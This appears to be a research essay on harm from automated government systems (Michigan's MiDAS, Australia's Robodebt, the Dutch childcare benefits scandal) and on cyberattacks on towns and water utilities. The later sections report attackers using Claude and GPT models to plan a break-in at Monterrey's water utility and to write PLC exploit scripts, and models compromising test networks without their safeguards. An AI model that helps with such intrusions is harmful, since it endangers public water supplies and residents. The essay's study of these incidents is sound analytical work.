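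On April 29, 2014, a judge dismissed a fraud finding that he attributed to a "glitch" in MiDAS, and other judges soon made similar rulings. Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor, told Bridge Magazine that agency staff had warned him about the problem that year because they were getting nowhere internally. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and been ignored, though the court could not tell which director he had advised. If MiDAS issued findings at a steady pace, about two-thirds of them came after the first ruling in April 2014.

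The agency did lack capacity in one respect, because people who could see the harm had no dependable way to stop it. That probably explains the system's 22-month run better than the layoffs do. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that she had been unaware of any problems, and that she switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff told her there were too many. A month later the US Department of Labor warned her that computers were not allowed to decide fraud cases. She replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the rules. By then she had the facts, legal advice and the power to act, so her reply looks like unwillingness rather than a lack of capacity.

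Michigan alone can't show whether staff cuts make such failures more likely. CNNMoney reported that about half the states were losing federal money for running unemployment benefits in 2012, so a better test would compare those states' fraud findings before and after the cuts. If the states that cut most had no more reversals than the others, Michigan's layoffs probably didn't cause its failures. The Michigan case rules out the idea that putting staff back into the process is enough, since 44% of the findings that went to investigators failed too.

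### What Michigan changed

Since August 2015, trained staff have had to investigate and decide every fraud case. A federal settlement made that binding in February 2017. The settlement also requires the agency to send findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records that can be matched to particular weeks, and wait for an appeal to finish before collecting (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on a computer-identified mismatch. In 2024 a state court approved a settlement in a separate class action, *Bauserman*.

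The agency kept MiDAS and later made the opposite error, paying claims that were not eligible. These payments totalled more than $245 million between January 2020 and October 2022, as claims surged during the pandemic, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Julia Dale, who became director in 2021, blamed leadership turnover, staff shortages and the faulty computer system, according to WEMU (2024). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had limited its ability to make necessary changes. A lack of capacity explains these later failures better than it explains the false accusations. In April 2023 the agency hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS with a system that it said would be easier to reprogram.

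## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal: failures at large agencies

Michigan's unemployment agency had money but had just laid off a third of its staff, so a defender of the hypothesis could still call it weak. That is harder to say of two national agencies in rich countries. Australia's Department of Human Services had about 35,000 employees and ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. In roughly the same years, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, demanded ruinous repayments from tens of thousands of parents. These cases can show whether money, staff and lawyers are enough to prevent this kind of harm, but not whether large agencies fail more often than small ones, because both are well known for having gone so badly.

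### How averaging created debts

Robodebt's averaging went wrong because Australian law sets most benefits according to what a person actually earns in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in all, then loses the job and lawfully draws benefits from January to June. Dividing A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights of the tax year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so the person appears to have A$13,000 of undeclared income. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the person seems to have been overpaid by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, but actually owes nothing. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

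Deanna Amato's debt arose because the department averaged her wages over all 12 months of a tax year, although she had worked full time for only half of it before stopping to study and claiming a student payment. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the royal commission into Robodebt, explained in The Conversation that the method suited few people. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with about 5% of those on unemployment and student payments and no more than 10% of those on parenting payments.

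The department had evidence that averaging was unreliable before Robodebt began. In 2014 its own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences, but it was reason enough not to use the method without checks.

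### Moving the burden of proof

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers seldom averaged income, and usually only when the person agreed that the result was accurate.

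Robodebt reversed this procedure. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department began to treat the tax figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. The department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, or about 290,000 a year, more than 14 times the old workload. The projected savings depended on using almost no staff.

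The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people reply online. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, yet the letters asked about work done up to five years earlier. Some employers had since closed, and some letters went to addresses people had left long before.

Pilots in 2015 had shown that many people would not respond, as about 60% of those contacted did not. Under the new rules, the department averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. Answering online could lead to the same result, because people who confirmed that their yearly total was correct received no warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

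After a public outcry, the minister, Alan Tudge, had staff carry out a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income. The department still used averaging for 52% to 66% of its debt calculations over the next three financial years. As in Michigan, adding an employee did little good while the agency's rules required staff to accept the averaged figure when they had no better information.

### Five years of warnings

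The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, already had its lawyers' 2014 advice against averaging. According to LSJ, the commission found no evidence that the department sent this advice to Human Services at the time. But Social Services officials passed on its substance in January 2015, and in February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, officials at Human Services had written a budget proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal that month.

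The warnings continued after the launch. This table draws on the Attorney-General's Department's summary and the commission's overview.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice on averaging | The commission found that the permanent head had officials drop the request |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging can't prove a debt | The department doesn't appeal, and keeps averaging other people's income |
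| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC all but finishes a critical report | The department never takes delivery of it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permitted | Social Services pays the bill and leaves the draft unfinished |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advise that a woman challenging her debt has good prospects | The department takes five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
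| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged data alone can't establish a debt | The minister learns of it five weeks later, and the government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

Several outside bodies could have intervened. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it while falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the legal problem. In April, the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited this conclusion for the next two years.

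The tribunal could overturn individual debts but not the scheme. It did not publish these rulings, so other recipients and even other tribunal members had no easy way to learn of them. Terry Carney, the law professor who made the March 2017 ruling, wrote an article about the problem in 2018, which helped prompt the Clayton Utz advice.

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and then Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. Masterton sued in February 2019, and the department responded by recalculating her debt to zero, which would have let it avoid a ruling. It settled Amato's case in November 2019 after accepting that it had no defence, and the court declared her debt unlawful.

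The royal commission judged that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports 220,439 online reviews before that point and 928,751 afterwards. About four-fifths of the reviews therefore took place when senior officials had good reason to know the method was wrong.

### How many people it harmed

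Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from 381,000 to more than half a million, mainly because they count different groups. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the widest count, 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. This is consistent with the government's figure of "more than 500,000 victims" in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The 381,000 are people who repaid some money and later got it back. On Carney's count, roughly 145,000 others received demands but had paid nothing when the government cancelled the debts.

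The Senate report *Accountability and justice* gives a third figure, about 433,000 people who faced demands totalling A$1.73 billion. The royal commission counted 93,000 more people, but its total of A$1.751 billion is only about A$20 million higher. That is a little over A$200 for each extra person, when the average debt was more than A$2,000. The Senate committee probably defined an affected person differently, rather than missing 93,000 victims. On either count, the government cancelled roughly A$1 billion in demands before anyone had paid them.

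The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued under the scheme, and it knew of a third such death. It was confident that there had been others, but the agency had no figures. A claim that Robodebt caused 2,030 deaths misreads a statistic. RMIT's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* explains that this is the number of people who died for any reason after receiving one of the scheme's first letters between July 2016 and October 2018. Among hundreds of thousands of recipients, many would have died in that time anyway.

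Employees suffered as well. One told the commission about listening to suicide attempts over the phone and later being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

Robodebt cost the Australian government more than twice what it saved. The government had budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings and got about A$406 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefits to parents in advance and checked their claims later. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves and keep proof. If they couldn't show that they had paid their whole share, or if paperwork was missing, the agency reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Under this *all-or-nothing* rule, a parent who received €10,000 and owed a contribution of €1,000, but could prove paying only €900, would have to repay the full €10,000. Parents whom the agency labelled as having acted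 deliberately or with gross negligence also lost access to an ordinary repayment plan.

From 2013 the agency used a risk model, trained on past cases, to score each application on how likely it was to be incorrect or fraudulent. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these employees were not told why the model had given a claim a high score. Because the model learned from data, it fits the EU's definition of an AI system fairly well, unlike Robodebt's fixed arithmetic.

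One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the agency still held records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years before. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021. Amnesty described the model's use of nationality as racial profiling because it treated people as riskier for belonging to a group.

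In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held parliament and the courts responsible as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the next month. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. Roughly 70,000 parents have since applied for compensation, and officials have accepted around 40,000 of them as victims.

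### What the model did and what the law did

The model selected the families the agency examined, and the all-or-nothing rule determined what happened to those with a fault in their paperwork. If the model selected 1,000 families who each received €10,000 a year, and staff found a €300 error in each of 200 files, the agency would demand €2 million under that rule. Reclaiming only the sums in error would reduce the total to €60,000, or 97% less. If a random draw replaced the model and turned up the same number of errors, the agency would still demand €2 million, but from different families.

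Anti-fraud teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped their clients' benefits as a group, so many victims were harmed in ways that did not involve the model. The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families in 2017.

The law's wording did not make the harshness inevitable, and the harm came mostly from how officials and judges read it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it ruled that the agency could reclaim a proportionate amount, even though parliament had not changed the law.

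The model itself still caused harm, because foreign parents would have faced more checks than Dutch parents with the same paperwork even if every repayment demand had been proportionate. A high score may also have made staff quicker to see an ordinary mistake as fraud, though measuring that would require giving the same files to reviewers with and without the score.

### Which part of capacity was missing?

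Neither agency lacked money. Australia spent almost A$1 billion on its scheme, and the Dutch agency collected the whole country's taxes.

A lack of technical staff was not the main problem at either agency. Staff at Human Services showed in 2014 that averaging gave different answers, and the Dutch agency built its own risk model, so it was both developer and deployer. Robodebt did have technical failings, such as screens that nobody had tested on users and a system that sometimes deleted income people had already declared, but fixing them would not have made the debts lawful.

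Whether Australia's Department of Human Services lacked *legal advice* is less clear. It had in-house lawyers, but when its acting head asked for advice in January 2017, 18 months after the launch, it had never obtained any on whether this use of averaging was lawful. Unlike a small town that might have had nobody to ask, it had its own lawyers and had already heard another department's answer. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the Dutch agency's benefits division, wrote that the agency had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not act on her memo, which became public only in 2020.

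The remaining element of capacity is the *authority to stop a system*. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, saw in 2015 that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She told her supervisor and her directors, and in January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Taylor and Palmen could both see the harm, but neither had a dependable way to get anyone to stop it, so in this respect both agencies had low capacity despite their large staffs.

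But a missing channel doesn't excuse the people at the top, who had the power to act and, by 2017, plenty of reasons to do so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

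Withnell and Wilson each withheld information from someone who might have acted on it, and a shortage of money, expertise or legal advice doesn't explain why. The royal commission pointed to pressure to deliver savings and a culture that discouraged bad news. Both can occur in organisations of any size, but a large agency's decisions affect more people.

The two cases therefore count against the view that serious harm requires a weak deployer, though weak deployers could still have a higher incident rate. Much of the detail known about both cases comes from the resources spent on investigating them. The Australian government gave the royal commission more than 958,000 documents, and a small agency's failure is unlikely to receive that kind of attention.

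### The people with the least capacity

A supporter of the hypothesis could revise it to say that harm concentrates where the affected people are least able to prevent or absorb it, whoever runs the system. In both cases, strong organisations harmed people who were in a weak position.

Robodebt's design gives this reply a good deal of support. Because the department averaged people's income if they didn't respond, a mistaken letter became a wrongful debt only if the recipient couldn't refute it. Suppose the department sends mistaken letters to 1,000 people who have payslips and confidence in dealing with officials, and to 1,000 who are ill, homeless or have moved house. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second correct the mistake, the first group is left with 100 wrongful debts and the second with 600. The department did offer vulnerable people help from staff, but for at least part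 of the scheme's life it excluded anyone without a current warning on their file, even if older warnings showed a history of illness or crisis.

The Dutch scandal fits as well. Carney cites the legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, who says legal checks on automated welfare systems failed because of complicated rules and appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid, and strong political pressure to be strict.

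A rich agency also has less reason to take care when its victims are unlikely to sue. If it expects only one victim in a hundred to sue, it has as little reason to take care as a *judgment-proof* deployer whose assets cover 1% of the damage, even though it could compensate everyone. Human Services was effectively in that position until 2019, when free legal representation made a court case possible. This may be the best explanation of why such rich agencies took as little care as poor ones.

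Neither scandal proves that harm falls hardest on the people least able to contest it. Almost everyone Robodebt pursued had been on income support, so there is no well-off group to compare them with. The Dutch scheme would make a better test, because childcare benefits also go to middle-income families. Researchers could compare parents with similar errors in their paperwork and see whether those with less money, or without a lawyer, were less likely to get a repayment demand reversed.

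If the reply is right, it supports requiring agencies to prove a debt before demanding money. That rule would have protected people from Human Services, and it would also protect the clients of a small county office. The original hypothesis suggests giving small deployers more help, which would not have protected anyone from Robodebt.

### Australia since 2023

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on both the public service and automation. It proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, under which people could seek a review and independent experts could examine the rules a system applies. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

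The clearest changes are in how people challenge decisions. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced its predecessor on 14 October 2024, and its members must report systemic problems they find in government decisions, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* (2024). The government also introduced a bill that month to strengthen outside scrutiny of public agencies. These reforms address the failure that kept the 2017 rulings from having any wider effect.

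Rules for automation have come more slowly. In July 2026 the government moved to regulate automated decisions, with the Attorney-General in charge, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. But the Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reported in September that the government had still not committed to safeguards for the tools its departments use. That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put the commission's two automation recommendations into law. OPAX, a legislation tracker, lists the bill as before parliament (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026).

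Another department, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, is restarting an automated system that penalises people on welfare. It began suspending some of the harshest penalties more than two years ago because of faulty software and failures to apply social security policy. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that the penalties would resume the following week. The department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving staff guidance, while welfare advocates said the government had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

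Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual cases but has neglected measures against harm to large numbers of people at once. The new tribunal can act only when someone brings it a case, and most people in Robodebt's pilots never answered the first letter.

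## Cyberattacks on municipalities and the part AI plays

The Australian and Dutch agencies did harm with systems they had chosen to run, but AI can also harm a town that runs none, if an attacker uses it to break into the town's computers. In February 2026, experts told a US Senate committee that AI was driving more frequent and sophisticated attacks on water utilities, and that rural and cash-strapped communities were at particular risk (Willson, 2026, *Water utilities brief Congress on uptick in AI-driven cyberattacks*). The committee's chair, Shelley Moore Capito, said the country needed better data on how often such attacks happen and how severe they are. Less than six months later, a wave of attacks on water systems supplied some of that data, though very little of it concerns AI.

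### The water attacks of July 2026

The attack on Braham, the Minnesota town of 1,700 whose well stopped feeding its water tower, was one of more than 30 in the state within a few days. The attackers targeted what TechRadar described as operational technology, the equipment that runs pumps, wells, water towers and sewage lift stations, rather than office networks. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) run much of this equipment. Some utilities connect them to the internet, often through a cellular modem, so that staff can check pumps remotely.

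The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described the method in a 30 July alert, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers found controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, then changed their passwords and network addresses. Operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing, and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Lost pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed in the night, McLaughlin reported for NPR.

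The damage depended on what the controller did and whether staff could manage without it. A utility loses less if a controller only monitors a tank than if it also starts the pump. Braham had stored water to draw on while its crew ran the pump by hand.

The reported number of attacks grew through August. At first, the FBI and EPA knew of incidents in at least seven states. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reported nine affected systems in Michigan, all operating safely according to an official. By 6 August the number of states had reached at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Later that month the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems during July. The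 states with confirmed reports included Minnesota, Michigan, South Dakota, Georgia, New Jersey and Alabama, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities* reported that the United States has about 50,000 community water systems that serve residents all year. CISA's count is roughly 0.2% of them and covers targeted systems, whether or not the attacks did any damage. Minnesota has under 2% of the US population but close to a third of the attacks in that count. The attackers may have concentrated on Minnesota, or the state may have been better at finding and reporting attacks. Its public bodies have had to report cyber incidents to the state since 2024, under a law that also requires Minnesota IT Services to publish yearly totals.

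CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. But CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations" in its bulletin of 30 July, although SecureWorld's later summary gives a different impression. CISA's two statements are compatible if "significant" means a long loss of supply. Running a plant by hand for weeks could still be a serious burden for a public works department of two people.

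US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The war with Iran had begun on 28 February. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026) reported that officials called the assessment preliminary and warned that the hackers might be posing as Iranians, although former intelligence officials thought such a deception unlikely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reported that President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead.

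### Why size gave little protection

Braham's size may not fully explain its weakness. CISA wrote that the attackers were targeting water organisations "of all sizes", and advised even those with mature security to look for undocumented modems installed by an operator, vendor or contractor. A utility can't protect a connection it doesn't know about, and a routine scan may miss a cellular modem.

The four Minnesota systems that became public were Braham and Maple Plain (about 2,000 people or fewer each), South St. Paul (about 20,000) and Plymouth (about 80,000). Roughly nine in ten US community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, so if the attackers had picked systems at random, about 27 of 30 would have been small. Only two of the four named systems are small, but four is too few to judge from, and larger cities may be more likely to make an attack public. Minnesota could show whether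 small systems were hit more or less often than chance would predict by publishing the sizes of the affected systems without their names.

Large utilities also have more equipment to lose track of. If each controller has a 1% chance of being left open to the internet, a town with two controllers has about a 2% chance of at least one exposed device, and a city with 100 has a 63% chance. Even if the city is five times as careful, with a 0.2% chance per controller, its overall chance is still 18%, nine times the town's. However, the town is more likely to lose its whole supply when something goes wrong, because one controller may run its only well. The same mistake with the same equipment can therefore lead to a higher incident rate at large organisations and a higher relative loss at small ones.

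Contractors make it harder to tell which organisation lacked capacity. Many small and medium-sized utilities hire outside firms to configure their systems, and some of these firms leave weak or factory-set passwords in place, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The FBI and EPA noted that third parties had set up similar networks for several victims, which may have let the attackers repeat one success at many customers. If a contractor makes the same mistake in 20 towns, the incidents are evidence about the contractor's work more than about the towns' own capacity. The contractor is then plausibly what accident economics calls the *least-cost avoider*, because it could correct the mistake once, in its own procedure.

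Christopher Hills, a security strategist quoted by SecureWorld, argued that replacing default passwords takes discipline and follow-through, not new investment. This is a fair objection to blaming the attacks on poverty, but follow-through takes staff time, and so does running a plant without remote access. If running Braham's plant in person adds two hours of work a day at $40 an hour, it costs about $29,000 a year, or $17 per resident. In a city of 80,000, the same cost would be less than 40 cents per resident. Remote access therefore saves the most labour per resident at small utilities, which are also the least able to afford to secure it.

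### Did the attackers use AI?

No official source has publicly tied AI to the Minnesota attacks. The FBI, EPA and CISA did not mention AI in their alerts of 30 July. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the end of July that Minnesota officials had not identified the type of controller involved, how the attackers got in or any flaw they used. An analyst at WaterISAC, the water industry's threat-sharing group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tactics were unsophisticated and often worked because a device had a weak password or none.

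The strongest official evidence of AI use against this kind of equipment is NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory (AA26-231A) that five federal agencies issued on 19 August. The agencies warned that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses in Siemens controllers, and that the attackers disguised these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The six sectors they targeted most were water, energy, manufacturing, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

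The agencies judged that the attackers were probably preparing for later attacks by learning how their targets work and testing tools. They did not report that the activity had stopped any pumps. They said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce a working script. That is a judgement by agencies with access to intelligence that the public can't see, but they gave no figures for how much time AI saves.

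The two episodes involved different manufacturers' controllers, though Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* came close to merging them. It reported that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of programmable controllers as a category, but the FBI had seen the July attacks only on two series made by Rockwell Automation, not Siemens. The Record's *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* reported that federal agencies had warned in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting several makers' controllers, including Siemens's. So the same group could be behind both episodes, but nobody has shown this publicly.

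The best-documented AI-assisted attack on a water utility happened in a large city. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility for metropolitan Monterrey, which has about five million people. The industrial security firm Dragos examined more than 350 files and other traces of the attack, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos reported in *AI in the Breach* that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and develop tools, and OpenAI's GPT models for analysis.

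The attacker got into the utility's office systems and tried but apparently failed to reach the equipment that controls the water, according to the summary in the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). The case therefore meets the OECD's definition of an AI incident. It also doesn't fit the expectation that AI-assisted attackers will mainly target small towns. One case can't establish a pattern, though, and this one became known because investigators obtained an unusually full record of the attacker's work, through the kind of investigation few small utilities could pay for.

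How much AI contributes depends on what the attackers could have done without it. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that attackers might once have had to buy a device or study its manuals before attacking it. AI shortens that work. For a state with a long-standing hacking programme, that may mean more attacks from the same number of people. It could also let a lone criminal carry out an attack that would otherwise never have happened. Counting every AI-assisted attack as harm caused by AI would be right for the criminal but would overstate AI's part in the state's attacks.

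### Ransomware with and without AI

Criminals were attacking city computer systems well before chatbots could write code. In March 2018, attackers hit the city of Atlanta with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. The attack disrupted bill payments and the municipal court, and some police officers went back to writing reports by hand. The attackers demanded about $51,000, and estimates of the attack's cost reached $17 million. US prosecutors later charged two Iranian men with attacking more than 200 victims, including hospitals and other public bodies.

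In May 2019, attackers locked many of Baltimore's systems and demanded 13 bitcoin, then worth about $76,000. The city refused to pay. House sales stalled because officials couldn't process the paperwork. The city estimated that the attack cost about $18.2 million in recovery work and lost or delayed revenue. Baltimore had around 600,000 residents and a budget of billions of dollars.

Both attacks predate the language models that attackers use now, so they provide a rough baseline. If AI matters, there should be more attacks, quicker attacks or a different mix of victims than in 2018 and 2019. Reports under Minnesota's law can't be used for this comparison, because public bodies there began reporting only in late 2024, when such tools were already common. The state's yearly report must cover the number and types of incidents and the categories of organisation that reported them, but it need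 not cover AI use or the size of the organisation.

The recent cases show how little the public usually learns about an attacker's tools. Saint Paul, Minnesota's capital, discovered an attack on 25 July 2025. Its 911 service kept working, but the city took down online payments for water bills and other services, and they were still offline more than a week later, CBS News reported. When city officials briefed state legislators the next month (City of Saint Paul, *Saint Paul's Response to Digital Security Incident*, 2025), they declined to publicly discuss who was responsible or specific forensic evidence, which was reasonable while the criminal investigation was still running. The public record therefore doesn't show whether AI played a part.

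Winona County, in south-eastern Minnesota, suffered two cyberattacks in one year. After the second, which involved ransomware, the governor sent the National Guard to help, according to CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*. The county preliminarily found that a different criminal was responsible for each attack, but this does not show what tools either used.

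Two unrelated attacks on one county could be bad luck rather than a sign of special weakness. If each of the roughly 3,100 US counties had a 5% chance of an attack every year, and one attack made another no more likely, about four counties would suffer two or more attacks in a given year by chance alone. Finding out whether Winona was unusually weak would require comparing its defences with those of counties that were not attacked.

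Ransomware has also hit water utilities. The US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, told legislators that such attacks in California, New Jersey and Nevada had forced water systems to operate by hand for a time. In November 2023, an Iran-affiliated group hacked a water system in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where workers halted pumping at one station and then ran it manually. The July 2026 attackers exploited much the same weakness at many more places.

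### What an attack costs a town and a city

In Cyentia's data, large companies have more incidents each, but small ones lose a larger share of their revenue. Nobody has published a comparable analysis for municipalities of different sizes. The attacks on Atlanta and Baltimore provide a starting point for estimating the cost to a big city.

Atlanta's estimated cost of $17 million comes to about $35 for each of its residents at the time, and Baltimore's $18.2 million to about $30. Costs probably don't shrink in proportion to population, because specialists have to find out how the intruder got in, rebuild the machines and restore the records whether a town has ten computers or fifty. If costs did shrink proportionally, an attack on a town of 1,700 would cost $50,000 to $60,000. If the smallest practical clean-up costs $150,000, the town's cost is $88 per resident, two and a half to three times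 that of Atlanta or Baltimore.

The town could end up paying much less than that. It may have paper records and a clerk who remembers how to use them. It may also get free help, as Winona County did from the National Guard, which moves the cost to the state's taxpayers. The relative loss then depends partly on whether the state can and will help.

### Who watches the network

Even the better-resourced levels of US government seem to doubt their defences. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte and the association of state chief information officers, 63% of state security chiefs were not confident that their state could secure the data of its agencies and public universities, Axios reported. About 47% lacked confidence in their ability to fend off AI-enabled attacks. These are opinions, and a security chief who has looked hard for problems may be less confident than one who hasn't. They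 also come from states, which usually have security teams, whereas some rural municipalities and school districts have no dedicated security staff.

Small utilities can make up for some of this by sharing warnings, but few do so. Only about 420 of the country's roughly 151,000 water plants belong to WaterISAC, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One expert's conclusion that under half a percent were paying attention to cybersecurity is too harsh, because only about a third of the plants serve residential communities all year, and utilities can take security seriously without joining. A few hundred large members could also serve a large part of the population. Still, with so few members, most small utilities must hear about an active attack from someone else. Braham did not learn that others were affected until its officials contacted the state's IT teams.

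The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, warns thousands of state and local bodies about threats and supplies some security services. It was free to local governments until its federal funding ended in September 2025 and it moved to paid membership. The fee is likely to matter most to the towns with the tightest budgets, which also have the fewest people to act on a warning. Towns deciding whether to pay will also tend to ignore how their membership helps others. When one member reports an attack, the rest can check for the same weakness, so they lose a source of warnings whenever a town leaves.

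Federal help reaches only some utilities. The EPA told Axios that it found weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025 and worked with the utilities to address them. Without the number of systems examined, this figure doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. In 2023 the EPA tried to require security audits of water utilities, but the agency withdrew the requirement after Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and some industry groups sued. Braham's mayor, Nate George, objected to similar requirements at the municipal level, arguing that states order upgrades without paying for them.

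A separate federal programme has given $1 billion to state and local cybersecurity projects. Divided equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, that would be about $11,000 each, too little to hire anyone, so pooling the money makes more sense. Project Franklin, which McLaughlin describes, sends expert volunteers to rural utilities, and its organisers now plan to support more utilities through the companies that already manage their security. Chris Hughes, one of two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, took part in the pilot and told NPR it was frightening to be "the only door" between his town's water and Iranian hackers.

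### Will strong defences keep their advantage?

Weak organisations may be only the first to face attacks that everyone will face soon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network's builders had hardened it and had not planted any way in. Both models did original security research during their attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

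On this evidence, the advantage of a hardened network over a weak one lasted less than eight months against the most capable models. But the tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran without their usual safeguards, though this difference matters less for attackers who can obtain a model without any. A set-up error also gave the models extra access at the start. Most importantly, nobody was defending the network. A large bank or national agency has staff who watch for intruders and can cut them off, while many small towns do not. The results therefore cast doubt on how long hardening a network will keep attackers out, but they don't show how much protection such staff would add.

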